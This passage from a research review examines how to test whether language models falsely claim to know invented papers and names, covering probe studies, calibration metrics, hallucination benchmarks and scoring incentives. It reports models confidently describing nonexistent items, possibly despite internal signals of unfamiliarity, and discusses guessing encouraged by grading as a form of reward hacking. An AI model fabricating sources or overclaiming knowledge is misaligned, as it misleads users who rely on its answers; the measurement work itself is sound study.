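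But steering had pushed the feature far beyond any value it reached on ordinary questions. When Che and Li set it to a high value within its natural range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. They then paired questions about known and unknown entities, whose abstention rates differed by 28 points. Copying the unknown-name feature's value from the unknown entity to the known one reproduced only 12% of that difference, and copying the known-name feature's value reproduced 5%. Neither effect was reliably above zero. The method can detect an effect, since setting a direction for refusing instructions to a natural value raised refusals by 29 points.

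The models may still have a usable signal despite these results. Che and Li also tested a broader direction, the average difference between activations for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value into questions about known entities reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention, but removing it from questions about unknown ones eliminated only 7%. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. Later parts of the model may compensate when one part is edited, an explanation that Che and Li consider for Llama. If so, the information exists in several places, and no single feature can show whether the model has registered that a name is unfamiliar. Che and Li also cite a 2026 study by Galeone and others, which found that the direction that best detects invented entities can differ from the one that controls refusal.

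### Detecting a name without declining it

Polish models show the widest gap between activations and answers. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Bielik models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on the names of athletes, writers, musicians and cities. Each category had 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names. The prompt asked the model to say in one sentence who or what the name referred to.

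Brzezinka trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to separate famous names from invented ones before the model had written anything. The area under the ROC curve was at least 0.99 for every model. If the probe's scores for famous and invented names are normally distributed with equal variance, this corresponds to a d′ of about 3.3 or more.

The answers alone gave almost no sign that the models could tell famous athletes from invented ones. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged. In the rest, the models claimed to know the athlete. Since 840 of the answers were about invented athletes, the false-alarm rate was at least 99.6%, even if all three exceptions were among them.

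Famous names are easy to separate from invented ones, but the probe did less well with obscure real athletes. Its areas under the curve there were 0.82 to 0.91, and some of that separation may come from how the invented names look. The signal therefore tracks familiarity much more than existence, so a real paper that the model never learned would produce a signal much like a foil's. The probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

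In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka extended the work to twelve models from four families. Probes separated real from invented entities in every family, but only Gemma-4-12B declined questions without intervention. Steering it in one direction raised refusals about well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and steering it in the other direction lowered refusals about unknown entities from 73% to 0%. Che and Li's objection may apply here too, because strong steering can have effects that the model's ordinary activations do not.

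Other work also suggests that whether a model admits ignorance depends on more than whether it lacks the knowledge. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked several models about people and found that some often declined when the name was little known, while others always wrote a confident-looking biography. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) found that Llama 3.1's rate of admitting ignorance differs sharply between languages. In Arabic, it answered "I don't know" or similar for 51.5% of the facts it did not know. The comparison covers only facts the model did not know, so differences in how much it knows in each language cannot by themselves explain the variation.

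### Judging a wrong answer

The trivia foils in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* are wrong answers, not invented sources, so a false alarm means the model accepted a wrong answer as correct. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 27B.

| Answer to be judged | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 59% | 1.78 | −1.14 |
| Plausible foil | 31% | 2.57 | −0.78 |
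| Easy foil | 11% | 3.07 | −0.33 |
| Unrelated foil | 2% | 5.08 | −0.14 |

The paper calls these values of c "conservative", although they reflect a readiness to say yes. The hit rate was at least 97% in every row, so nearly all the change in both scores comes from the false-alarm rate. A fixed cutoff would produce the same pattern if easier foils look less like correct answers, so the model need not have become more cautious as the foils got easier.

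The researchers also trained a probe on the activations at the line break just after the answer, before the model reaches the instruction to check it. The probe predicted whether the model would accept its own wrong answers with an area under the curve of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for predictions from the model's stated confidence and the probability of its answer. The activations therefore contained information about the coming judgement that was missing from the model's stated confidence.

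An intervention gave stronger evidence that the model can use this information. Scrambling the answer reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the original activations only at the line break brought it back to 0.89. Removing only the activations at the line break had no effect, apparently because the last word of the answer carries much of the same information. Similar redundancy could also explain Che and Li's results.

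Gemma answered about three quarters of the trivia questions correctly, so it could often use the right answer to reject a foil. An invented paper has no right version to compare it with, so the model can rely only on the title's unfamiliarity.

### Unfamiliar statements and stable beliefs

A model's claim can be compared with its belief only if the belief is stable. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* tested the stability of beliefs in 21 models by putting 100 statements in the prompt and then asking about a true statement that the model had accepted without them. The added statements were fictional in some prompts, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, and synthetic in others, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

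The median model stopped accepting 27% of the true statements about cities after the fictional prompts and just over half after the synthetic ones. For word definitions, the figures were 34% after fictional statements and 49% or 67% after synthetic ones, depending on how the researchers had made the synthetic statements. The difference was less clear for medical statements. The researchers also trained probes to recognise true statements from activations. Counting the fictional or synthetic statements as true in training changed how the probes classified less than 8% of the true statements in every subject.

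So unfamiliar inventions change models' answers more than famous ones do. It is less certain whether they change the models' beliefs, because the models could answer that a statement was neither true nor false, which counted as no longer accepting it, and a page of nonsense might make that answer seem appropriate. Either way, someone testing for dishonesty should ask about each foil in a separate conversation, because a run of invented names could change the answers meant to reveal what the model believes.

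### Three explanations of a false alarm

A model may claim to know a foil because nothing in its activations marks the foil as unfamiliar. Alternatively, the activations may contain a signal that the foil is unfamiliar, but the signal may have no effect on the answer, or its effect may be outweighed by a tendency to be helpful. Only in the last case could the claim be dishonest in Ren and colleagues' sense, because the model would be contradicting what it would say without that tendency.

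A model's tendency to answer may have causes other than sycophancy. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked models about invented entities using 15 kinds of relation. Models made up more answers for relations that they represent in a simple, uniform way, and refused to answer more often for the others. The paper proposes that a uniform rule lets the model produce a plausible answer for any name, including one it has never seen. In the Claude circuit, this would mean that the features promoting an answer are stronger for some questions than for others, regardless of what the user wants.

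Asking about the same foil in several ways would help. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for errors that persist however the model is asked, and "semantic illusion" for errors a model makes even though it knows the fact and can answer correctly on another occasion. If a model claims to know a foil under every wording, the error fits "confabulation", but if it rejects the foil when asked neutrally, the error is closer to a "semantic illusion". Persistent claims could mean either that the model has no internal signal that the source is unfamiliar or that the signal doesn't affect its answer, so the tester also needs to look at activations.

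Two measurements together could separate all three explanations. The first tests a probe on the foils that the model claims to know, because a probe can do well across all foils on average and still fail on these. The second uses a prompt that penalises guessing, for both real items and foils.

| Explanation | Activations for the claimed foils | Effect of penalising guesses |
|---|---|---|
| No internal signal | Resemble those for known items | Hits and false alarms fall together |
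| Signal does not reach the answer | Differ from those for known items | Hits and false alarms fall together |
| Signal overridden | Differ from those for known items | False alarms fall much more than hits |

On this basis, the existing evidence suggests that different errors have different causes. The error about Karpathy's paper is closest to the first row, because the familiar name activated the features for a known answer. The Bielik models have the activations described in the other two rows, but Brzezinka did not give them a reason to hold back, so their false claims could belong in either row. Gemini explains terms that it rejects when asked directly, which fits the last row best, though nobody has published a probe of its activations for those terms. No published study appears to have made both measurements on the same foils, and most of the work on activations used small open models.

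Even a result in the last row could mean that the model was trusting the user that the paper exists. A tester could rule this out by saying in the request that the paper may not exist. If a model consistently denies the paper when asked neutrally but still summarises it without a caveat after that warning, the summary would be much harder to explain as a mistake.

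## How foil scores compare with calibration and hallucination metrics

Most published figures on the reliability of language models come from ordinary questions with known answers, not from foils. These measures can rank two models differently than a foil test does, and some measures with the same name measure different things. For example, Fortune (2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had stated a hallucination rate of 4.2% for its new model GPT-6 Astra, then changed the figure to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, measured a hallucination rate of 51% for the same model.

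### Calibration, the Brier score and AUROC

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Measuring this requires a probability for each answer. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 70–80% and 80–90%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

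ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between each probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower is better for both. A model that always gives a probability of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25.

The AUROC of confidence is the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. It depends only on the order of the confidence levels, so halving all of a calibrated model's probabilities would leave its AUROC unchanged, but the model would no longer be calibrated.

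All three results depend on how the tester obtains the probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that confidence expressed in words, given as a number, or calculated from the probabilities of the model's words measures different things. Models that express their confidence in words are mostly overconfident.

To apply these measures to a familiarity test, suppose Models A and B from the earlier example also state how likely each paper is to be real. Model A claimed to know 90 of 100 real papers and 40 of 100 invented ones, while Model B claimed to know 60 and 10. Model A now says it is 69% sure a paper is real whenever it claims to know the paper, and 14% sure whenever it denies knowing it.

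Of Model A's 130 claims to know a paper, 90 (69%) are about real papers. Of the 70 papers it denies knowing, 10 (14%) are real. Model A is therefore perfectly calibrated, even though it claims to know 40% of the foils.

Model B would be calibrated if it gave a probability of 86% for its claims and 31% for its denials. The table also includes Model C, which claimed to know 10 papers of each kind and would be calibrated if it gave 50% every time.

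| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Papers classified correctly | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| AUROC, real against invented | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.53 | 0 |
| c | −0.51 | +0.51 | +1.28 |

By false-alarm count, Models B and C tie and do far better than Model A, although Model C is only guessing. The ECE does not distinguish the three. The Brier score and the AUROC correctly rank Model C last, but only d′ and c together also show that Model A claims familiarity more readily than Model B.

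Model A's 40 false claims matter less when the user sees the percentages, because "69% sure" is fair warning to look the paper up. A user who asks for a summary and gets one without the percentage has no such warning. A false-alarm rate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### Why calibration depends on the share of foils

Now suppose the tester uses only 25 foils and Model A behaves exactly as before. It claims to know 90 real papers and 10 invented ones, so 90% of its claims are true and its stated confidence of 69% is far too low. With 400 foils, it claims to know the same 90 real papers and 160 invented ones, so only 36% of its claims are true and 69% is far too high.

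| Foils, with 100 real papers | Claims that are true | Denied papers that are real | ECE | Brier score | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 90% | 40% | 0.22 | 0.17 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| 100 | 69% | 14% | 0 | 0.18 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| 400 | 36% | 4% | 0.22 | 0.19 | 1.53 | −0.51 |

Bayes' rule explains the change. Model A claims to know 90% of real papers and 40% of invented ones, so each claim multiplies the odds that the paper is real by 2.25 (0.90 ÷ 0.40). With equal numbers of each, the odds start at 1 to 1 and become 2.25 to 1, a 69% probability that the paper is real. With four real papers for every invented one, they start at 4 to 1 and become 9 to 1, or 90%.

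The Brier score is hard to compare across lists for the same reason. Model A's score is slightly better with 25 foils (0.17) than with 100 (0.18), but a model that knew nothing would score 0.16 on the shorter list by saying "80% sure" about every paper, because 80% of the papers on it are real.

Calibration on a foil test is a poor guide to calibration in use unless the test has a realistic share of invented papers. The realistic share probably varies a lot between users. Titles copied from a library catalogue are nearly all real, whereas GPT-4 invented almost half of the references that Agrawal and colleagues asked it for in 2023, so the same stated confidence cannot be calibrated for both.

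By contrast, d′ and c are calculated from the hit rate on real papers and the false-alarm rate on foils, so adding more foils of the same difficulty does not change them. This holds only if the model's behavior stays the same, and it may change if many strange titles appear in one conversation.

### Confidence in one's own answers: meta-d′

The AUROC in the first table compares real papers with invented ones. Researchers more often use AUROC to test whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and this version also depends on the share of foils. Model A is 69% confident in its claims. It gives a denied paper a 14% chance of being real, so it is 86% confident in its denials. With 100 foils, this AUROC is 0.60. With 25, it is 0.32, which is worse than guessing, because Model A is still more confident in its denials but a larger share of them are wrong.

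Meta-d′, which the psychologists Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced in 2012, avoids this problem. The tester counts how many true claims and how many false claims came with high confidence, then does the same for denials. Meta-d′ is the value of d′ at which an ideal respondent with a comparable threshold would produce that pattern.

Suppose Model A reports its confidence as "sure" or "not sure" instead of as a percentage, and says "sure" only when a title's familiarity exceeds Model B's stricter threshold. It will then be sure of 60 of its 90 true claims and 10 of its 40 false ones. Because its confidence draws on the same evidence as its answers, its meta-d′ for claims equals its d′ of 1.53. If it instead says "sure" for a random two thirds of its claims, it will do so for about 60 of the true ones and 27 of the false ones. Its d′ is still 1.53, but its meta-d′ is 0 because "sure"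 is unrelated to whether a claim is true.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes meta-d′ as the gold standard for this kind of sensitivity and notes that it has the same units as d′, so researchers can divide meta-d′ by d′. A ratio of 1 means the model's confidence uses all the information behind its answers, and a lower ratio means some of that information is lost. The ratio can exceed 1 if the model gets more information after answering, for instance by thinking again before it rates its confidence.

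The original version of Model A gives 69% for every claim of familiarity and 14% for every denial. Its confidence therefore adds no information beyond the answer itself, and there is no variation within claims or denials for meta-d′ to measure. A perfectly calibrated model can thus be unable to distinguish its false claims from its true ones.

This ability matters most when the user or a program filters a model's answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) measured how much accuracy improved when models kept only the most confident half of their answers. The improvement correlated at 0.80 with an information-based measure related to meta-d′. Accuracy after filtering still depended mostly on how much the model knew to begin with.

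Meta-d′ is also the hardest of these measures to use, because it needs a confidence rating for every answer and enough answers at each confidence level. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, did not use it because the commercial services they tested showed actions, such as searching or abstaining, rather than calibrated confidence. They recorded those actions on 200 questions with widely known answers and 200 about news that probably appeared after the models' training ended.

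Without web search, the five models abstained on 43% to 77% of the news questions and on at most 0.5% of the others. If every attempted answer counts as a claim, each model had a d′ of at least 2.4. But 58% of the news questions contained a clue such as a year or the word "recent", compared with one of the 200 others. The models may therefore have recognised both the kind of question and the limits of their knowledge.

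### Accuracy and abstention

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of short factual questions, each with a single correct answer. Each response is graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the main measures are proportions that do not require confidence ratings.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions |
| Abstention rate | not attempted ÷ all questions |
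| Accuracy when attempted | correct ÷ (correct + incorrect) |

A wrong answer and an abstention lower a model's accuracy equally. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. But o4-mini answers almost all the questions and gets more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

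A model that answers only the easiest question can score 100% on accuracy when attempted. Testers should therefore report this metric with the abstention rate, just as they should report a false-alarm rate with a hit rate.

Even together, these figures do not separate sensitivity from the criterion. Because nobody knows in advance which answers the model knows, an abstention may be an admission of ignorance or an unnecessary refusal. Denying familiarity with a foil is always correct, since the model cannot know anything about it, but a denial about a real paper remains ambiguous. SimpleQA leaves abstentions ambiguous too, but it can check whether an attempted answer is true, which a foil test cannot do for a claim of familiarity with a real paper.

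### The AA-Omniscience index and hallucination rate

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test that penalises wrong answers. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 subjects, from law to software. In one, the model had to give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The model has no search tool and is prompted to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then sorts the answers into four groups. For the coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted.

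The index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, gives a point for each correct answer and takes one away for each incorrect answer:

Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The AA-Omniscience Index ranges from −100 to 100. A model that abstains on every question scores 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original study. The top model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only 4.8.

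The hallucination rate leaves out every question that the model got right:

Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. The October figures in the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Each rate is the share of false answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, not among all its answers.

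The difference is large for models that know a lot. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. It must have answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is between 51% and 63% of those it did not get right. The next table gives the same calculation for other models, and figures derived from Artificial Analysis' rounded results are approximate.

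| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4–5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers. This can happen because the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, which differs between models. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its rate is 30 ÷ 60, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, it still gives 30 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 30 ÷ 40, or 75%.

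A false-alarm rate cannot rise in this way, because the foils are the same for every model and learning about real papers does not remove any of them from the test. A lucky guess on AA-Omniscience counts as correct and drops out of the hallucination rate, but a guess about a foil is always wrong because any description of a foil is false.

Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate counts every wrong answer, although Artificial Analysis describes it as the tendency to guess when the model does not know the answer. A model that knows a legal case well but misremembers its date makes an error without claiming to know something unfamiliar. A high hallucination rate is therefore weaker evidence of overclaiming than a high false-alarm rate.

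A low rate may reflect only caution, as a low false-alarm rate may. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%.

Results from different versions of the test are hard to compare. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for that model on the older question set. A month later, the model's rate on version 1.1 was 4%. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, but this should barely change a strong model's rate, because the model would mostly get those questions right and the rate excludes correct answers. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 51% to 50%. Something else may have changed for Gemini, such as the model itself, which Google was still releasing in stages.

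### Questions that make no sense

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench is closer to a foil test because its questions have no correct answer. Its 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics combine real technical terms in ways that look legitimate but are incoherent. Three language models classify each answer as clearly rejecting the question, partly recognising the problem or accepting the nonsense.

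Arena, a site that compares language models, reports detection rates for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting, counting only a clear rejection as detection. The rates range from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48%. The newest models in this comparison date from early 2026.

A foil tests whether the model recognises that a name is unfamiliar. A BullshitBench question contains only familiar terms, so the model has to notice that they do not fit together. A model could therefore reject an invented paper because it does not know the title, then accept a nonsensical question about a real one. The two tests share a difficulty, since both kinds of question imply that there is something to explain.

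Longer reasoning did not reliably improve the detection rate, and it lowered the rate in several model families. Arena suggests that training models to reason teaches them to solve whatever problem they receive rather than question it. These results are better evidence about reasoning than most of PhantomBench's comparisons because they come from comparing models with and without reasoning. But they concern incoherence rather than familiarity, so they may not apply to invented names.

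The test also has no sensible questions for comparison, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. One of the three judges is Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in first place, and the other two come from OpenAI and Google. The judges agree about 80% of the time, so the gap between 91% and 2% is reliable, but differences of a few points are doubtful.

### Why grading can favour guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Adam Kalai and three colleagues, is the best-known argument that tests themselves encourage false claims. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in 2026. The argument's two parts cover how models first learn from text and how developers evaluate them afterwards.

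The first part links producing statements to judging them. If a model produced only valid statements, its probabilities could also be used to sort valid statements from errors, so where that sorting is hard, some errors in a model's output are unavoidable. The paper shows that the error rate in generated text is at least roughly twice the error rate on a yes-or-no test with equal numbers of valid statements and errors, even if the training text contains no mistakes. This yes-or-no test closely resembles a familiarity test with targets and foils.

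Arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday or the title of a dissertation, are especially hard to tell from errors because they can't be inferred from other facts. In the 2025 paper, three popular chatbots were asked for the title of Kalai's own dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) estimated that if half of the facts of some kind occur only once in the training text, a calibrated model would make up about half of the facts of that kind it states.

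"Calibrated" can also mean that the probabilities of a model's statements match those in its training text, rather than that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model that answers "I don't know" stops imitating the training text at that point and so avoids an error. This is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* can say that hallucinations are not inevitable.

The second part of the argument is about why models do not answer "I don't know" more often. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Guessing then raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right. For example, suppose a model can correctly answer 50 of 100 questions and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others. It scores 50 if it abstains on the others and 55 on average if it guesses, but guessing also produces an average of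 45 false statements.

But if a model loses k points for a wrong answer and has probability p of being right, it can expect p − k(1 − p) points from answering. That is positive only when p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if at least this confident |
|---|---|
| 0 | any confidence above 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues propose that ordinary benchmarks should include such penalties and state them in the instructions, so that a model can adjust its caution. AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1. The size of the penalty can change which model ranks first. On the approximate figures above, Claude Fable 5.2 beats Gemini 4 Argon by 67 to 46 at a penalty of 1, but at a penalty of 9 it would score about −29 and Argon about 30. They would be level at a penalty of about 3. These estimates assume that both models' answers would stay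 the same, although a model told about a larger penalty might well abstain more.

It is unclear how much of models' behaviour this arithmetic explains, though the arithmetic itself is hard to dispute. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI had cut its hallucination rate from 92% to 51% in one generation, and a few weeks later the rates across leading models ranged from 4% to 59%. These companies compete on much the same benchmarks, so grading alone cannot explain the differences between them. A defender of the grading explanation could reply that Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its overall ranking, so developers now have some reason to discourage guessing. Both points suggest that developers can change this behaviour when they choose to.

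Direct evidence from models' answers is mixed. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 142 factual questions, asked in full and again with the crucial reference removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" If models have learned always to guess, they should guess at the incomplete questions too.

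Given incomplete questions, the models asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time. When they did answer, 52.0% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. Three quarters of all wrong answers had no hedge such as "I think", and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. The models guessed often and seldom marked their guesses as guesses, which fits the account that grading encourages guessing. But they asked for clarification or declined in a third of cases, and the study did not test whether grading caused either behaviour.

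A further objection is that not every false claim in a foil test is a guess by an uncertain model. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, explained many of PhantomBench's invented terms that it rejected when asked directly, although guessing an explanation earns no points. Training on graded tests might have encouraged a general habit of answering, but the argument that scoring rewards guessing does not predict that the model would respond differently to the two wordings.

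Like a stricter instruction, penalties raise c but do not directly improve d′. They help most when the model already has information about what it does not know but fails to use it.

The theory's definition of error is also disputable. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the 2023 framework a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could contain, whether or not it is true. By that definition, a model that repeated claims from the bixonimania preprints would be stating facts, and one that correctly described a newly discovered disease might be hallucinating.

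### What each measure detects and misses

None of these measures can establish dishonesty, which requires comparing a statement with the model's own belief, as MASK does.

| Measure | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | Claims to know invented items | Whether a low rate comes from good discrimination or from denying everything |
| d′ and c | Ability to tell real from invented items, and readiness to claim them | Whether stated confidence is accurate, and whether details about real items are true |
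| ECE | Gaps between stated confidence and accuracy | A model that gives the same uninformative probability every time; changes with the share of foils |
| Brier score | Poor calibration and poor discrimination combined | Which of the two is at fault; changes with the share of foils |
| AUROC of confidence | Whether confidence is higher for right answers than wrong ones | Confidence that is too high or too low throughout |
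| Meta-d′ | How well confidence picks out the model's own errors | How readily the model claims to know things, and whether its percentages are calibrated |
| SimpleQA accuracy and abstention | How many facts the model gives correctly and how often it declines | Whether it declined questions it could have answered |
| AA-Omniscience index | Correct answers minus wrong ones | The difference between cautious ignorance and knowledge cancelled out by errors |
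| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | How common wrong answers are overall, and whether the model was guessing or misremembering |
| BullshitBench detection rate | Clear rejection of incoherent questions | Unfamiliar names, and needless objections to sensible questions |

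## What makes a familiarity test valid

A familiarity test is valid if its scores reflect how well a model tells works it knows from works that do not exist (d′) and how readily it claims to know either (c). No published test appears to ask a model whether it knows real and invented sources and report both measures. The table shows how close the main tests come to doing this.

| Test | Targets | Foils | Question | Who judges the answer | Can d′ and c be computed? |
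|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-Claiming Questionnaire (Speed) | Real names and terms | Invented ones, such as "cholarine" | How familiar is it? | Nobody, since the answer is a rating | No, the hit rate is missing |
| Bacteria (Münch and colleagues) | 3,884 real species | 200 invented names | How much is known about it? | Nobody, since the answer is a rating | Yes, from the published answers, for models that rated both lists |
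| HalluLens (Bang and colleagues) | Subjects of 5,000 Wikipedia questions | 9,950 invented names | What can you tell me about it? | Llama-3.1-70B | Roughly, because real names got different questions |
| PhantomBench (Jung and Gonen) | Common and rare real concepts | 62,411 invented names | Does it exist? What does it mean? When? Where? | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not from the paper, which plots the hit rates without numbers |
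| Generated references (Agrawal and colleagues) | Real titles the model produced | Invented titles the model produced | Does it exist? Who wrote it? | The tested model, which compares its own lists of authors | d′ roughly, c not |
| Hitler references (Dutta and colleagues) | 115 films that contain one | About 880 films that do not | What about that scene? | A second language model | Yes, approximately |
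| *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* | 600 questions that real works answer | 300 questions with no correct source | The question, with or without a request for citations | Databases, then a language model with web search | No, it counts fabricated citations |

Agrawal and colleagues' work is the closest in subject, and Dutta and colleagues' is the closest in scoring. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* calculates both d′ and c, but its foils are wrong answers to trivia questions. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) pairs 50 questions about real things with 50 about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A model can reject Norlandia because the name sounds made up, so a good score on this set is weak evidence that the model can detect the limits of its memory.

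### Judging free-text answers

Small errors in judging whether a free-text answer claims knowledge distort d′ most when false alarms are rare. Suppose a model claims to know 60% of the targets and 2% of the foils, which gives a d′ of 2.31. A judge that misclassifies 5% of claims and 5% of abstentions would produce rates of 59% and 6.8%, and d′ would fall to 1.72. The HalluLens judge disagreed with human judgments roughly 5% of the time.

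A tester who has estimated the judge's error rates from hand-labelled answers can undo most of this:

true rate = (reported rate − share of abstentions judged as claims) ÷ (1 − sum of the two error rates)

In the example, (0.068 − 0.05) ÷ 0.90 recovers the true 2%. Diep (2025), in *When Models Fabricate Credentials*, applied this correction to a judge's decisions about whether models had disclosed that they were AI, after checking 200 of those decisions by hand.

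Human raters can agree with each other and still mislabel answers. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, two raters agreed on 92.5% of the answers they both scored for correctness. But both had often marked a reply as wrong, rather than as an abstention, when the model only asked which team or person the user meant. The researchers later had to relabel 247 replies.

The judge also needs a rule for the silent substitutions that Jung and Gonen describe. A model asked about the invented "deathinducing excitation" may explain the real "death-inducing signaling complex" without mentioning the change. The user will probably think this answer describes the foil. The judge could count such answers separately, as neither claims nor abstentions.

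### Real papers that the model does not know

The hit rate depends on both a model's knowledge and its candour, meaning how reliably it claims to know the papers it does know. Suppose Model D knows 60 of 100 real papers and claims all 60, plus 10% of the 40 it does not know, for 64 hits. Model E knows 80 but claims only 62 of them, plus 10% of the other 20, also for 64 hits. If both claim 10% of the foils, each has a d′ of 1.64 and a c of 0.46, even though Model E knows a third more papers and does not claim 18 of those it knows.

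This ambiguity affects the results of *KGHaluBench*, in which GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. All the questions concerned real entities, and the abstention rates alone cannot show why the models declined.

One remedy is to sort the targets by how likely a model is to have learned them, using citation counts as a convenient guide. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked the 100 records by hand. Of these, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper. Among the real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75). Accuracy began to improve at around 90 citations, and above about 1,200 the model reproduced records almost word for word.

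These thresholds come from one model and one field, and the model chose the papers, so the sample could not include papers it could not recall at all. The thresholds agree fairly well with the bands in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, which treats scientific papers with 2 to 49 citations as obscure and, in computer science and related fields, papers with at least 1,000 as well known. Historians cite less than computer scientists, so a test that covers several fields should use separate bands for each.

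How often a title appears in the training data would be a more direct guide, but few developers publish that data. For most of their models, Jung and Gonen had to assume that names rare in one large corpus are also rare in others.

The next table shows how a model's results might vary with the fame of the targets when the foils stay the same.

| Targets | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
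| Famous papers | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Moderately cited papers | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Obscure papers | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.16 |

The model's threshold is 1.28 above the peak of the foil curve in every row, because the false-alarm rate is the same. The model seems much more reluctant to claim obscure papers because c measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves, and that midpoint moves when the targets become less familiar. Comparing two models by c therefore requires targets that both models know equally well, while comparing them by −z(false-alarm rate) requires only the same foils.

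The other remedy is to follow the familiarity question with a question about the paper's content or authorship. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 learned titles and first authors earliest, needed many more citations to learn the journal, and hardly learned years at all. Thelwall's results showed that years are also easy to guess. The first author is a better thing to ask about because a model can seldom infer it from the title.

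The tester should ask for the first author of every target, including those the model denies knowing, and should do so in a separate conversation. The results for 100 real papers might look like this:

| | Names the first author | Does not name the first author |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to know the paper | 45 | 15 |
| Denies knowing the paper | 4 | 36 |

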